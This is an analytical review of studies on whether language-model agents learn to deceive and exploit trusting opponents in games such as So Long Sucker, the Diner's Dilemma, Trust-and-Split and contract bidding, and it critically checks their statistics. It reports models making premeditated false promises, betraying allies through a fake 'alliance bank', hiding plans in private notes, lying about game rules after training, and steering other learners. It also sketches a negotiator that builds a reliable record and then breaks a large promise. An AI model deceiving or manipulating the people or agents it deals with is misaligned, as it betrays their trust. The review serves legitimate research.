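John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950 so that every alliance has to end in betrayal. Four players take turns placing coloured chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below it captures the pile. Anyone who runs out of chips must get some from another player or drop out. Players can promise to return chips or to help each other later, but only the last player left wins.

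*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports results from 162 games between Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. In short games, where each player started with three chips, Gemini won 9 per cent and GPT-OSS 67 per cent. In long games, where each started with seven, Gemini won 90 per cent and GPT-OSS 10 per cent.

Gemini cheated its allies by offering to hold their chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to give the chips back later, then announced that the bank was closed. The author also found 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public messages. In one, Gemini privately described Yellow as weak and planned to join Blue to eliminate Yellow, then betray Blue. In public, it invited Yellow to work together.

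These win rates are uncertain. A follow-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game. Then We Let Humans Play Against Them* (2026), reports that Gemini won 70 per cent of the long games and GPT-OSS 20 per cent, but doesn't explain why these figures differ from the earlier ones. All of these percentages are multiples of ten, so they could come from as few as ten games. Seven wins in ten games would be compatible with a true win rate between 35 and 93 per cent.

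The follow-up also counts 146 games between AI players instead of 162. It may exclude the 16 games in which four copies of Gemini played each other, which would account for the difference. That wouldn't explain its total of 698 games, since 146 AI games and 605 games with people add up to 751.

### Does Gemini cooperate with equals and exploit the weak?

The author bases this claim on a comparison between the mixed games and the 16 games that Gemini played against itself.

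| Phrases in the messages | Mixed games | Gemini against itself |
|---|---|---|
| "Alliance bank" | 23 | 0 |
| "Rotation" | 12 | 377 |
| Phrases the author counts as gaslighting | 237 | about 0 |

"Rotation", a scheme in which the players take turns fairly, came up about 24 times per game when Gemini played itself and less than once in ten mixed games. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so the conversation depended on who was playing.

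Gemini could have produced the contrast between the all-Gemini and mixed games by cooperating for as long as others did, without judging whether its opponents were equal or weak. Four copies of one model are likely to make similar proposals and accept them, and once one player mentions "rotation", all four can repeat it. In the mixed games, a Gemini player that proposed taking turns might have found that nobody else kept to the plan.

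The other models were not always weaker than Gemini, since GPT-OSS won about seven times as many short games. Showing that Gemini treats weak players differently would require comparing its behaviour in short and long games, or seating two copies of Gemini with two other models and seeing whom the copies betray. Gemini's note about Yellow isn't enough to show this, because a player in So Long Sucker can be weak simply from having few chips.

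The author also contrasts the even win rates of the four copies, about 25 per cent each, with Gemini's dominance in the mixed games. But four copies of one model will average 25 per cent however ruthlessly they play, because every game has one winner.

The gaslighting count is even weaker evidence. It adds up the uses of four phrases: "look at the board" (89), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). An honest player might use any of them, for example by telling an opponent to look at the board when it claims a capture that never happened.

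### People against the models

Between 19 January and 19 February 2026, 605 people completed games against three AI players each. They won 88.4 per cent of the games, compared with an expected 25 per cent if all four players were equally good. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7 per cent of its games.

Only about a tenth of the sessions led to a finished game, so some people may have quit because they were losing. The author points out that just 0.7 per cent of those who quit after at least one turn had already lost all their chips and been eliminated. But a player who expects to lose would usually quit before being eliminated.

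The author attributes the result partly to infighting, because 86 per cent of the AI players' captures targeted other AI players. Two of each AI player's three opponents were also AIs, so choosing targets at random would have produced about 67 per cent. The models targeted each other more often than chance would predict, but much of the 86 per cent is due to most of their opponents being AIs.

The games with people also cast doubt on the claim that Gemini exploits weak opponents. In at least 231 of them, Gemini 3 Flash played alongside two of the models it had beaten in the long games, yet the phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times across all the games with people. The author suggests that Gemini may have dropped out too early to set up its bank, but if it was looking for credulous opponents, two of the earlier ones were still there.

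Faults in the game make all of this harder to interpret. In *Which AI Lies Best?*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one user reported winning without losing a chip because the AI players announced captures and then made other moves. Another said they placed a green chip on a green chip and captured nothing, and the models' messages still described the lower chip as yellow. A third said they got stuck when the game prompted them to donate chips.

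The author, who posts there as lout332, fixed the donation fault and acknowledged using language models to help write the web page. No academic paper existed at that point, though the game records were public. The complaints were about the version for human players, and the games between models may not have had the same faults. If they did, some apparent betrayals may have been failures to keep track of the chips.

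### Which of the five steps do these games show?

Agents in both games observe what others do and act differently towards different players. They also draw some inferences, as when Kimi noted that its army threatened Italy or Gemini wrote that Yellow was weak. But these inferences are about armies and chips, which reset in the next game. No diary entry or private note quoted from either game identifies a player as someone who believes false promises.

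Diplomacy agents can remember earlier play within a game through their diaries and records. Neither study describes giving agents notes from finished games, as Ellawela did with reputations in Avalon, so a victim's credulity in one game could not have made it a target in the next. Some betrayals helped the betrayer, including Russia's conquest of Turkey and Gemini's alliance bank. It is uncertain whether any of these gains came from knowing the victim, because neither study compares them with what the same agent would have gained from the same position without knowing the victim's history.

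## When one model profits from another's trust, has it learned to do so?

The betrayals in Diplomacy and So Long Sucker may have come from players that would have cheated anyone. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied simpler games in which they could compare what each agent planned, promised and did in every round. They put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. Each group played one of six games for ten rounds, and the researchers ran 20 of these ten-round series in each condition.

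### A plan, a promise and an action

A round has three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others' announcements.
2. The agents publicly announce their actions one after another, in a fixed order. The announcements are cheap talk.
3. Each agent reads all the announcements and secretly chooses its action.

The agents then see what everyone did and earned. Each agent gives every other agent a trust score from 1 (will definitely defect or lie) to 5 (reliably follows through) and explains the score in a sentence or two. The agent receives these notes when it writes its next plan. The agents know each other only by letters, so GPT is not told that it is playing against Llama.

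Promise deception is when an agent announces an action other than the one it plans, and commitment breaking is when it takes an action other than the one it announced. The premeditation rate is the share of broken commitments in which the agent had also announced something other than its plan. This rate was above 96 per cent for GPT and Llama in some games, but the planning prompt includes separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest to the agent that the two can differ.

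Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested this with GPT-5.4 agents that gathered resources and wrote messages freely. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Among agents with the same goals, there were about four rounds of impulsive deception for every round of premeditated deception. Among competing agents the ratio was reversed, but most of their planned deception was withholding information. High rates of planned false promises may therefore depend partly on a protocol that makes every agent announce something.

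### One round of the Diner's Dilemma

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, the bill is $10, each pays $2, and each comes out $3 ahead. Suppose one diner, M, promises to order the cheap dish while planning to order the expensive one, and then does so. The other four order the cheap dish, as they promised. The bill rises to $16, or $3.20 each, so M comes out $6.80 ahead and the others $1.80 each. M's promise counts as promise deception, and breaking it counts as premeditated because M already planned to break it when making it.

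Switching from the cheap meal to the expensive one gains a diner $3.80 and costs each of the others $1.20, whatever they order. The expensive meal is therefore each diner's best choice, and if all five order it, each gets $2. M doesn't need to model its opponents to decide what to order. Its promise benefits M only if it persuades another diner who would have ordered the expensive meal to order the cheap one, which is worth $1.20 to M.

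### Who lost in the mixed groups

In the mixed groups, Shi and colleagues placed one agent among four copies of another model. The table shows average payoffs per round in the Diner's Dilemma, first for the single agent and then for the other four.

| Single agent | Other four | Single agent announces first | Single agent announces last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 / 2.37 | 0.23 / 2.68 |
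| Llama | Claude | 0.02 / 2.62 | −0.10 / 2.67 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 / 2.60 | 6.31 / 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 / 1.95 | 5.54 / 1.98 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.01 / 2.00 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |

Llama earned less than its partners in every such group, while GPT and Claude earned the same as each other. The researchers also tried two outsiders among three copies of another model, and in that setup two Llamas earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents. The paper doesn't explain this reversal. The labels may be wrong, because a similar reversal appears in another game, El Farol Bar. Four Llamas broke 98 or 99 per cent of their announcements around a single outsider, but with two outsiders the reported rates are 93 and 97 per cent for the outsiders and 43 and 52 per cent for the Llamas.

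According to Shi and colleagues, the gaps appear in Round 0, before any agent has seen another keep or break a promise, so GPT and Claude can't yet have inferred that Llama was credulous. The researchers argue that the models interpret promises differently from the start: Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. A model that orders the expensive option regardless of what others announce will then profit from one that orders the cheap option when others promise to do the same. This isn't exploitation in the sense used here, because the first model hasn't detected the credulity it profits from.

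Models also often break promises when they have no past play to learn from. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned announcements to nine other models in one-shot versions of the same six games. The models acted differently from their assigned announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

### Did Llama lose by believing false promises?

Shi and colleagues measured how models respond to each other's words by calculating how often one agent's action matched another's announcement. When Llama announced first, its orders matched the GPT agents' announcements 52 per cent of the time and the Claude agents' 55 per cent. GPT's orders matched Llama's announcements 43 per cent of the time, and Claude's matched them 80 per cent of the time. By this measure, Claude followed Llama's announcements more than Llama followed Claude's. But two agents that both announce and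 order the expensive dish also count as a match, even if neither influenced the other.

Llama's payoff averaged 0.02 when it played with four Claude agents. It would have earned 2 if everyone had always ordered expensive, and each cheap order lowered its payoff by 3.80, so it must have ordered cheap in about 52 per cent of rounds (1.98/3.80). The Claude agents would then have earned 2 + 0.52 × 1.20 = 2.62, exactly their reported average, if they had ordered expensive every time, so they must have done so in practically every round. Yet they broke only 14 per cent of their announcements and had told Llama the truth in the other 86 per cent.

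The same calculation for GPT, combined with the matching rates, gives a rough picture of when Llama ordered cheap:

| Other four | They announced cheap | Llama ordered cheap when another agent announced cheap | Llama ordered cheap when another agent announced expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 79% | 39% | about 0% |
| Claude | 14% | 75% | 48% |

The GPT results fit the researchers' explanation, since Llama ordered cheap almost only when GPT agents had promised to do the same. The Claude results mostly don't fit it, because when Llama ordered cheap, a given Claude agent had honestly announced an expensive order about four-fifths of the time, so there was usually no false promise for Llama to believe. These figures are averages over all the rounds, and the pattern may have varied between rounds.

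Llama may simply have had a habit of ordering cheap. In groups of five Llamas, the agents nearly always did so and earned 2.99 on average, but they broke their announcements 98 per cent of the time, usually by announcing an expensive order and then placing a cheap one. This lie is strange because a diner gains nothing by making the others expect a larger bill, and it doesn't fit a model that treats announcements as binding. Llama may have lost money as much because the models differ in what they order by default as because they differ in how they interpret promises.

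GPT didn't always take advantage of the Llamas. As the only GPT agent among four Llamas, it ordered expensive almost every time it announced last. When it announced first, the payoffs imply that it ordered cheap in about two-thirds of rounds, although the Llamas ordered cheap in about 97 per cent of them. Each time it ordered cheap, it gave up $3.80. An agent that had noticed the Llamas' habit and wanted to exploit it would have ordered expensive in both positions.

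Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama lost more when it announced last because it had read more of the others' promises and trusted them. But every agent reads all the announcements before it orders, so announcing last only gives an agent more information for its own announcement. Also, when Llama played among Claude agents, its payoff depended little on when it announced.

### Did Llama learn to distrust?

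If GPT and Claude had learned to exploit Llama, the payoff gaps should have widened as the models accumulated notes. Shi and colleagues say the gaps persisted through all ten rounds, but they report payoffs for mixed groups only as ten-round averages, which can't show whether the gaps grew.

When Llama announced first, its published trust scores for the GPT agents averaged 1.21 in the first five rounds of the series and 1.77 in the last five. When it announced last, the averages were 1.26 and 1.19. Llama therefore distrusted GPT almost from the start and still lost money to it. Its trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.08 to 3.27 when it announced first and from 1.86 to 3.24 when it announced last, although it lost the most to them.

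The rising trust in Claude makes some sense, because the score measures whether agents do what they announce, and the Claude agents mostly did. Llama's mistake was in its own orders, since always ordering expensive would have raised its average to about 2. This is another belief-action gap, and the prompts may have contributed to it. The agents receive their notes when they plan but not when they choose, so at the last stage Llama gets four new promises and its own plan, but no reminder that these agents have lied before. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis covering the same experiments, describes self-reported trust as decoupled from behavioural outcomes.

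### GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma

One of the groups without outsiders does seem to have learned to exploit trust. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who volunteers gets 0. A player who doesn't gets 1 if somebody else volunteers, but everyone gets −5 if nobody does. In groups of five GPT agents, the rate of commitment breaking rose from 10 per cent in Round 0 to 36 per cent in Round 4, then stayed between 31 and 38 per cent. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT learned to free-ride as the others showed they were willing to volunteer.

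An agent could reasonably reach that conclusion from its notes. If each of the other four volunteers independently with probability v, an agent that doesn't volunteer earns 1 − 6(1 − v)⁴ on average. When v is above about 36 per cent, this is more than the 0 a volunteer earns.

But if GPT learned this, it didn't benefit. The agents' average payoff fell from −0.12 in Round 0 to −1.53 in Round 9. These averages imply that nobody volunteered in one to three of the 20 groups in Round 0, and in seven or eight of them in Round 9. Five copies of one model with similar notes are likely to decide at the same time that somebody else will volunteer. Agents that learned from their results should have responded to these failures by volunteering more often.

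Only 4.5 per cent of the broken commitments were premeditated. This counts against learning from past rounds, because an agent is given the notes when it plans. If it had learned from them to rely on the others, it should already have planned not to volunteer. However, the agent is also asked to plan how it will react to the announcements. If it wrote that it would volunteer unless two others promised to, and then didn't volunteer because they had promised, the researchers would class the break as impulsive even though it followed the plan.

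Some broken commitments may have been generous, since an agent also breaks its commitment if it announces that it won't volunteer, sees that nobody else will, and then volunteers. The published rate doesn't separate these cases from selfish ones. Changing circumstances can also increase deception without any learning about opponents. In their resource-gathering simulation, Shi and colleagues found that fabrication rose two- to sevenfold from early to late rounds as the agents' settlement ran down its supplies.

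Most importantly, the five GPT agents, like the copies of one model in Avalon, had no differences in disposition to discover. The test with scripted opponents would suit this game better. One GPT agent would play among scripts, only some of which volunteer reliably.

### When experience reduced deception

In several other groups of five copies, agents broke fewer commitments as the rounds went on. The table compares some of these groups with GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

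| Model and game | Broken in Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 9 | Payoff in Round 0 | Payoff in Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Claude, Public Goods | 100% | 17% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| GPT, Public Goods | 97% | 62% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 52% | 10% | 2.08 | 2.65 |
| GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 33% | −0.12 | −1.53 |

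Fewer lies didn't always mean more cooperation. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents ordered expensive meals throughout. They falsely promised cheap orders in Round 0, but after that they mostly announced their orders truthfully. In Public Goods, each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. GPT became honest about contributing almost nothing. Claude's payoffs imply that its average contribution rose from zero to about two tokens, so its promises in that game became more truthful and more useful.

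GPT never made this change when it played the Diner's Dilemma with copies of itself. It broke 97 per cent of its announcements over the ten rounds and earned 2.00 in each round, because every agent ordered the expensive meal and none was persuaded by another's lies.

GPT did change with different partners. As the only GPT agent among four Claudes, it broke just 21 per cent of its announcements when it announced first. It hadn't yet heard the others' announcements for that round, so the difference probably came from its notes on earlier rounds. This is fairly good evidence that the model remembered its partners' behaviour and adjusted to it. But it changed only what it announced, and it kept ordering the expensive option and gained nothing by its honesty.

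### An empty bar

El Farol Bar is a better candidate for learned exploitation than the Volunteer's Dilemma. Five agents each decide whether to go to a bar. Those who go get 10 each if at most two go and −5 each if more do, and those who stay home get 0. Llama agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed home. A player facing four Llamas would stay home if it believed them, but if it knew their habit, it could go and collect 10 every time.

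A single Claude among four Llamas averaged 7.40 when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last, so it must have gone to the bar in at least 74 and 86 per cent of rounds respectively. A single GPT agent averaged only 1.30 and 3.30. (Shi and colleagues write that the gaps in this game were below 0.40, but their table has gaps of up to 8.51.) Both models had identified the Llamas' announcements as false, and their trust in the Llamas averaged between 1.01 and 1.14 in the last five rounds. GPT seldom acted on this. Claude either acted on it or tended to go to the bar regardless.

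The Llamas' weakness was their predictability, but they lost nothing when Claude exploited it, because staying at home is worth 0 whoever else goes out. A Claude agent that believed the Llamas in Round 0 and went to the bar in every later round would average 9, so the reported averages don't rule out learning. Comparing Claude's choices in Rounds 0 and 1 would show whether it changed them after seeing the Llamas stay at home.

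## Can training make language models exploit particular opponents?

Language models often fail to act on what they have learned about an opponent's habits. Reinforcement learning could change this by making a model more likely to repeat moves that earned more in past games, whether or not it can explain why they worked. But a trained model that beats an opponent may have learned a fixed strategy that happens to work against that opponent, or it may have learned to identify its opponent and adjust.

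In the coin game, where A wins if the coins match, suppose that A trains only against opponents that show heads 60 per cent of the time. It will learn to show heads every time, which earns 0.2 tokens a round, and it gains nothing by watching its opponent. Against a new opponent that shows tails 60 per cent of the time, it would lose 0.2 tokens a round. If half of A's training opponents favoured heads and half favoured tails to the same degree, always showing heads would earn nothing on average. A could then profit only by watching the early rounds and adjusting, so only this kind of training teaches it to infer anything from an opponent's play.

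*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) supports this reasoning, though its agents were not language models. They were sequence models, which choose each move from the record of the game so far. After training against a varied pool of simple opponents, they could identify each opponent during play and settle on the best response to it. They ended up defecting against each other if they trained without the pool or were told at the start of each game whom they faced.

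Most training experiments with language models use one opponent at a time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their bargaining models for profit against a single untrained model. Liu and colleagues adapted agents to a particular opponent by simulation, without training.

### A false claim about rock and scissors

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models to play Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each round, both players privately receive a hand (rock, paper or scissors). Each coin is worth 10 to the player whose hand wins under the usual rules and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both secretly state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. Both see the hands and the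 claims before the next round.

Suppose A holds scissors and B holds rock, so that the coins are worth more to B.

| Claims | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A claims 0, B claims 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Both claim 10 | 5 | 50 |
| A claims 10, B claims 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the players report their hands honestly and leave all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5.

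When Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train copies of a model against each other, the agents learned a greedy strategy of reporting their hands honestly and then claiming all the coins. This happened with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

The agents learned to lie when they had a more trusting opponent. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B, which they set to low reasoning effort and did not train. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to earn more at GPT-OSS's expense. In some rounds, Qwen held scissors, knew that GPT-OSS held rock, and said that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to Qwen and GPT-OSS should claim fewer. GPT-OSS accepted this. In one example, it reasoned about the arithmetic of the split without considering that the other player might be deceiving it. An agent trained against GPT-5 nano, a small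 OpenAI model, learned the same lie after about 150 steps, although the researchers could afford only one such run.

GPT-OSS was credulous in the strict sense, because it could have rejected the claim from its own knowledge of the game. The lie hurts the victim far more than it helps the liar. Against a partner that claims all the coins when they are worth more to it and none otherwise, a player that always claims everything averages 52.5 and leaves its partner 25. If the player also lies whenever it has the weaker hand, and the partner always believes it, the player averages 55 and the partner gets nothing. The small model may therefore have gained mostly from greedy claims against a cooperative partner, and little from the lie.

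The small model received a record of the earlier rounds, but it may not have used that record to discover that GPT-OSS tended to accept a particular lie. Training may instead have reinforced the lie over many games until it became a habit stored in the model's weights. Piche and colleagues did not test the trained model on unfamiliar opponents. If a sceptical opponent rejected the claim in the first round, a model that adapts to its opponent should stop making the claim, while one with a fixed habit would repeat it.

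### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that earlier researchers had developed for small neural networks. It changes how the training algorithm evaluates a move. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the move's advantage, which is how much more the agent went on to earn than it did in other games with the same deals. Advantage Alignment also counts what the move did for the other player:

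credit = a + c × b × s

In this formula, a is the agent's own advantage, b is the other player's advantage, s is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, weighted toward recent ones, and c sets the strength of the added term. Suppose c is 1 and a generous claim slightly hurts the agent (a = −0.1) and helps the other player more (b = 0.4). If the game has gone well for the agent so far (s = 0.5), the credit is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training makes the generous claim more likely. If it has gone badly (s = −0.5), the credit is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3, and training makes the claim less likely. The agent learns to be generous to players who have treated it well and to punish those who haven't.

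The algorithm needs both players' rewards during training, but the finished agent sees only what any player sees. The agent played about half of its training games against earlier versions of itself, so that it wouldn't adapt only to the latest one.

The next table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents received ordinary training, and the cooperative agents received training that rewarded them for the two players' combined payoff.

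| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy players and cooperated fairly well with each other. They had met neither the greedy nor the cooperative agents in training, but they still responded to how their opponents played. In one game, an agent claimed more after its partner had been greedy and became generous again two rounds later when the partner did, which is retaliation rather than exploitation.

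They also seem to have taken advantage of cooperative agents, earning an average of 44.9 while the cooperative agents earned 37.1. But these averages cover eight training runs, two of which failed and produced greedy agents. If those two played against cooperative agents the way ordinary greedy agents did, the agents from the other six runs must have averaged about 43 and their partners about 44. The apparent exploitation would then come entirely from the failed runs.

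A second game gives some evidence of exploitation. Two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages, and each can see what the items are worth to the other. The Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 and their always-cooperative partners earned 102.7. The same correction changes these scores to about 131 and 114, which narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. The agents may have started claiming more because these partners never retaliated, or they may have claimed slightly too much from the start. Comparing their claims in the first and last rounds would show which happened.

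The researchers looked for weaknesses in the finished agents by training new models against them, as they had done against GPT-OSS. The new models could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate. But the method worked only with Qwen2.5 models. In three attempts with Olmo 3 7B, the output became malformed.

### Steering an opponent that is still learning

In the cases so far, the opponent's weakness existed before the trained agent met it. When the opponent is also learning, an agent can try to influence what it learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, in games with two possible moves and no messages.

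One copy, the naive learner, saw only the moves of the previous round. After every 20 rounds, the training algorithm changed this copy's weights to increase its payoff in those rounds. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. Its weights changed only after 100 rounds, to increase its total payoff over all of them. A move that lowered the shaper's payoff in the first 20 rounds could therefore increase its total if it changed the naive learner's play in the shaper's favor for the next 80.

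The table shows average payoffs per round after training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Matching pennies is the coin game. In Chicken, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If neither swerves, both lose 5. In the Stag Hunt, both players get 4 if they cooperate, but a player that cooperates alone gets nothing.

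| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent could have guaranteed itself a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it learned to cooperate with a player that almost always defected. To bring this about, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. In the Stag Hunt, the shaper's influence benefited both players.

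The coin game shows that this differs from counting an opponent's habits. The shaper won almost every round, yet both players showed heads as often as both showed tails. Unless some runs settled on heads and others on tails, a count of the opponent's moves would have shown about half heads and half tails, so the opponent must have been predictable from one round to the next in a way the count would miss.

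The shaper also did not need an opponent that was easy to exploit from the start. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with naive learners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. The shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against all of them, though they had to encourage the least cooperative learners for longer. An agent that instead exploited a fixed weakness would do best against the most cooperative learners and have much less to gain from the least cooperative ones.

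Extra information alone doesn't explain the result. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the moves in the current 20 rounds, both still ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the better-informed learner scored higher, 2.60 to 1.38, but after the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves, it lost 1 to 3. Its earlier success had come from the moves the two models happened to favour at the start.

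However, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent, adjusting some training settings for each game and opponent, and evaluated it with that same opponent. A shaper may therefore have learned a routine that works only on the opponent it trained with. They did not test whether it could steer an opponent it had not encountered in training.

Most language models that negotiate today don't change their weights between deals, so nobody could steer them in quite this way. But an agent that adapts to its record of past play is also learning, and another agent might influence what it learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, some agents had learned to adapt within a game while their weights stayed fixed. Agents trained against them learned to extort them and took a larger share of the reward. A negotiator could do something similar by keeping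 its word in several small deals until the other side's notes describe it as reliable, then breaking a promise in a large one.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also revise their strategy in words. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs ten days but charges $6,500. Neither meets both conditions, so each has a reason to lie. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based on the bidders' public statements. Another copy compared these statements with the bidders' true capabilities and counted the false claims.

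After a five-round session, one bidder reviewed both bidders' statements and the result, then rewrote its own instructions. It did this only once, and its rival did not revise anything. The next table shows the results when the instructions included nothing about deception.

| Model | Wins before | Wins after | Turns with a false claim before | Turns with a false claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
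| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

All six models won more often and lied in more of their turns. Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to win by lying better, but the "before" figures are a poor basis for comparison. They are identical to the results of an earlier experiment in which each bidder made a single proposal. There, the two bidders' win rates add up to no more than 20 per cent, so the client must usually have chosen neither. When bidders debated over several rounds, one of them always won, so the average win rate was 50 per cent without any learning. If the "after" figures come from sessions of several rounds, as the description of the method suggests, the change of format could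 explain the whole increase in wins.

The earlier lying rates are also doubtful. If a bidder makes only one statement per contest, the share of contests with a lie must equal the share of turns with a lie, but the reported figures for Qwen are 88 per cent of contests and 52 per cent of turns.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a strategy learned in one scenario carried over to nine others. Qwen and Gemini won in all nine when they had been encouraged to deceive while revising their instructions. Agents that had revised nothing won in one or two. Qwen won in six when it had been encouraged to be honest. The researchers infer that deception transfers more easily than honesty, but for Qwen the difference was three scenarios. In the original scenarios, agents encouraged to be honest still made false claims in about 40 per cent of their turns. Among these agents, Gemini and Kimi made more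 than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that revised their instructions without guidance.

The nine scenarios offered new contracts but no unfamiliar opponents with different weaknesses, and the client was always GPT-4o. The bidders lied to the client about their own prices, deadlines and skills, and a bidder can promise to meet every deadline without knowing anything about its rivals. If the strategies did carry over, the agents had learned to deceive in general, or perhaps to make the kinds of claims GPT-4o favoured. To test whether agents target a particular opponent's weaknesses, a researcher would need both credulous and sceptical clients, as in the test with scripted opponents described earlier.

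### A system built to recognise strategies

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, designed their program to identify its opponent. The program plays MicroRTS, a simple war game in which two players gather resources, produce units and try to destroy each other. The players exchange no messages or promises, and both can see the whole map.

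The researchers described a strategy by six features, such as how many workers gather resources, which units to produce and whether to attack or defend. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B wrote 50 strategies in these terms. The researchers had 30 of them play each other and used the 900 results to train a small network that predicts which of two strategies will win. They did not train the language model.

In a new game, the program goes through four steps, and repeats them every 200 time steps:

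1. It summarises what the opponent has done, for example how often its workers gathered resources and where its units attacked.
2. The language model reads the summary and identifies the opponent's strategy in terms of the six features.
3. The program searches all possible strategies for the one that the network expects to do best against it.
4. The language model turns that strategy into orders, with the help of tips written by experts.

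The main opponents were copies of the same language model, each following one of the 50 strategies throughout a game. The table shows how often the program beat the 30 strategies used to train the network and the 20 that were new to it.

| Version | Familiar strategies | New strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 90% | 95% |
| Changes strategy only between games | 89% | 92% |
| Language model picks the counter-strategy | 79% | 92% |
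| No expert tips | 43% | 67% |

The program did slightly better against strategies it had not seen before, probably because they were weaker on average. These strategies were all combinations of the same six features, but Xu and colleagues also tested the program against 13 existing MicroRTS programs that were not written in terms of those features. Its results against them were broadly comparable to those of agents trained with reinforcement learning, better against some and worse against others.

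The version that changes strategy only between games comes closest to learning a weakness in one encounter and using it in the next. After each game, it analyzes the opponent's moves and chooses a strategy for the next. It did almost as well as the full program, so one game may provide enough information, at least against opponents that never change.

But the network may have led the program to a strategy that works against nearly everybody, whatever the opponent did. When the researchers supplied an opponent's true strategy instead of having the language model identify it, the program's choice won 93 per cent of games against new strategies, about the same as before. Either the language model identified strategies almost perfectly, or the best counter-strategy seldom depended on identifying them correctly. Giving the program the record of a different opponent would distinguish between these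 explanations.
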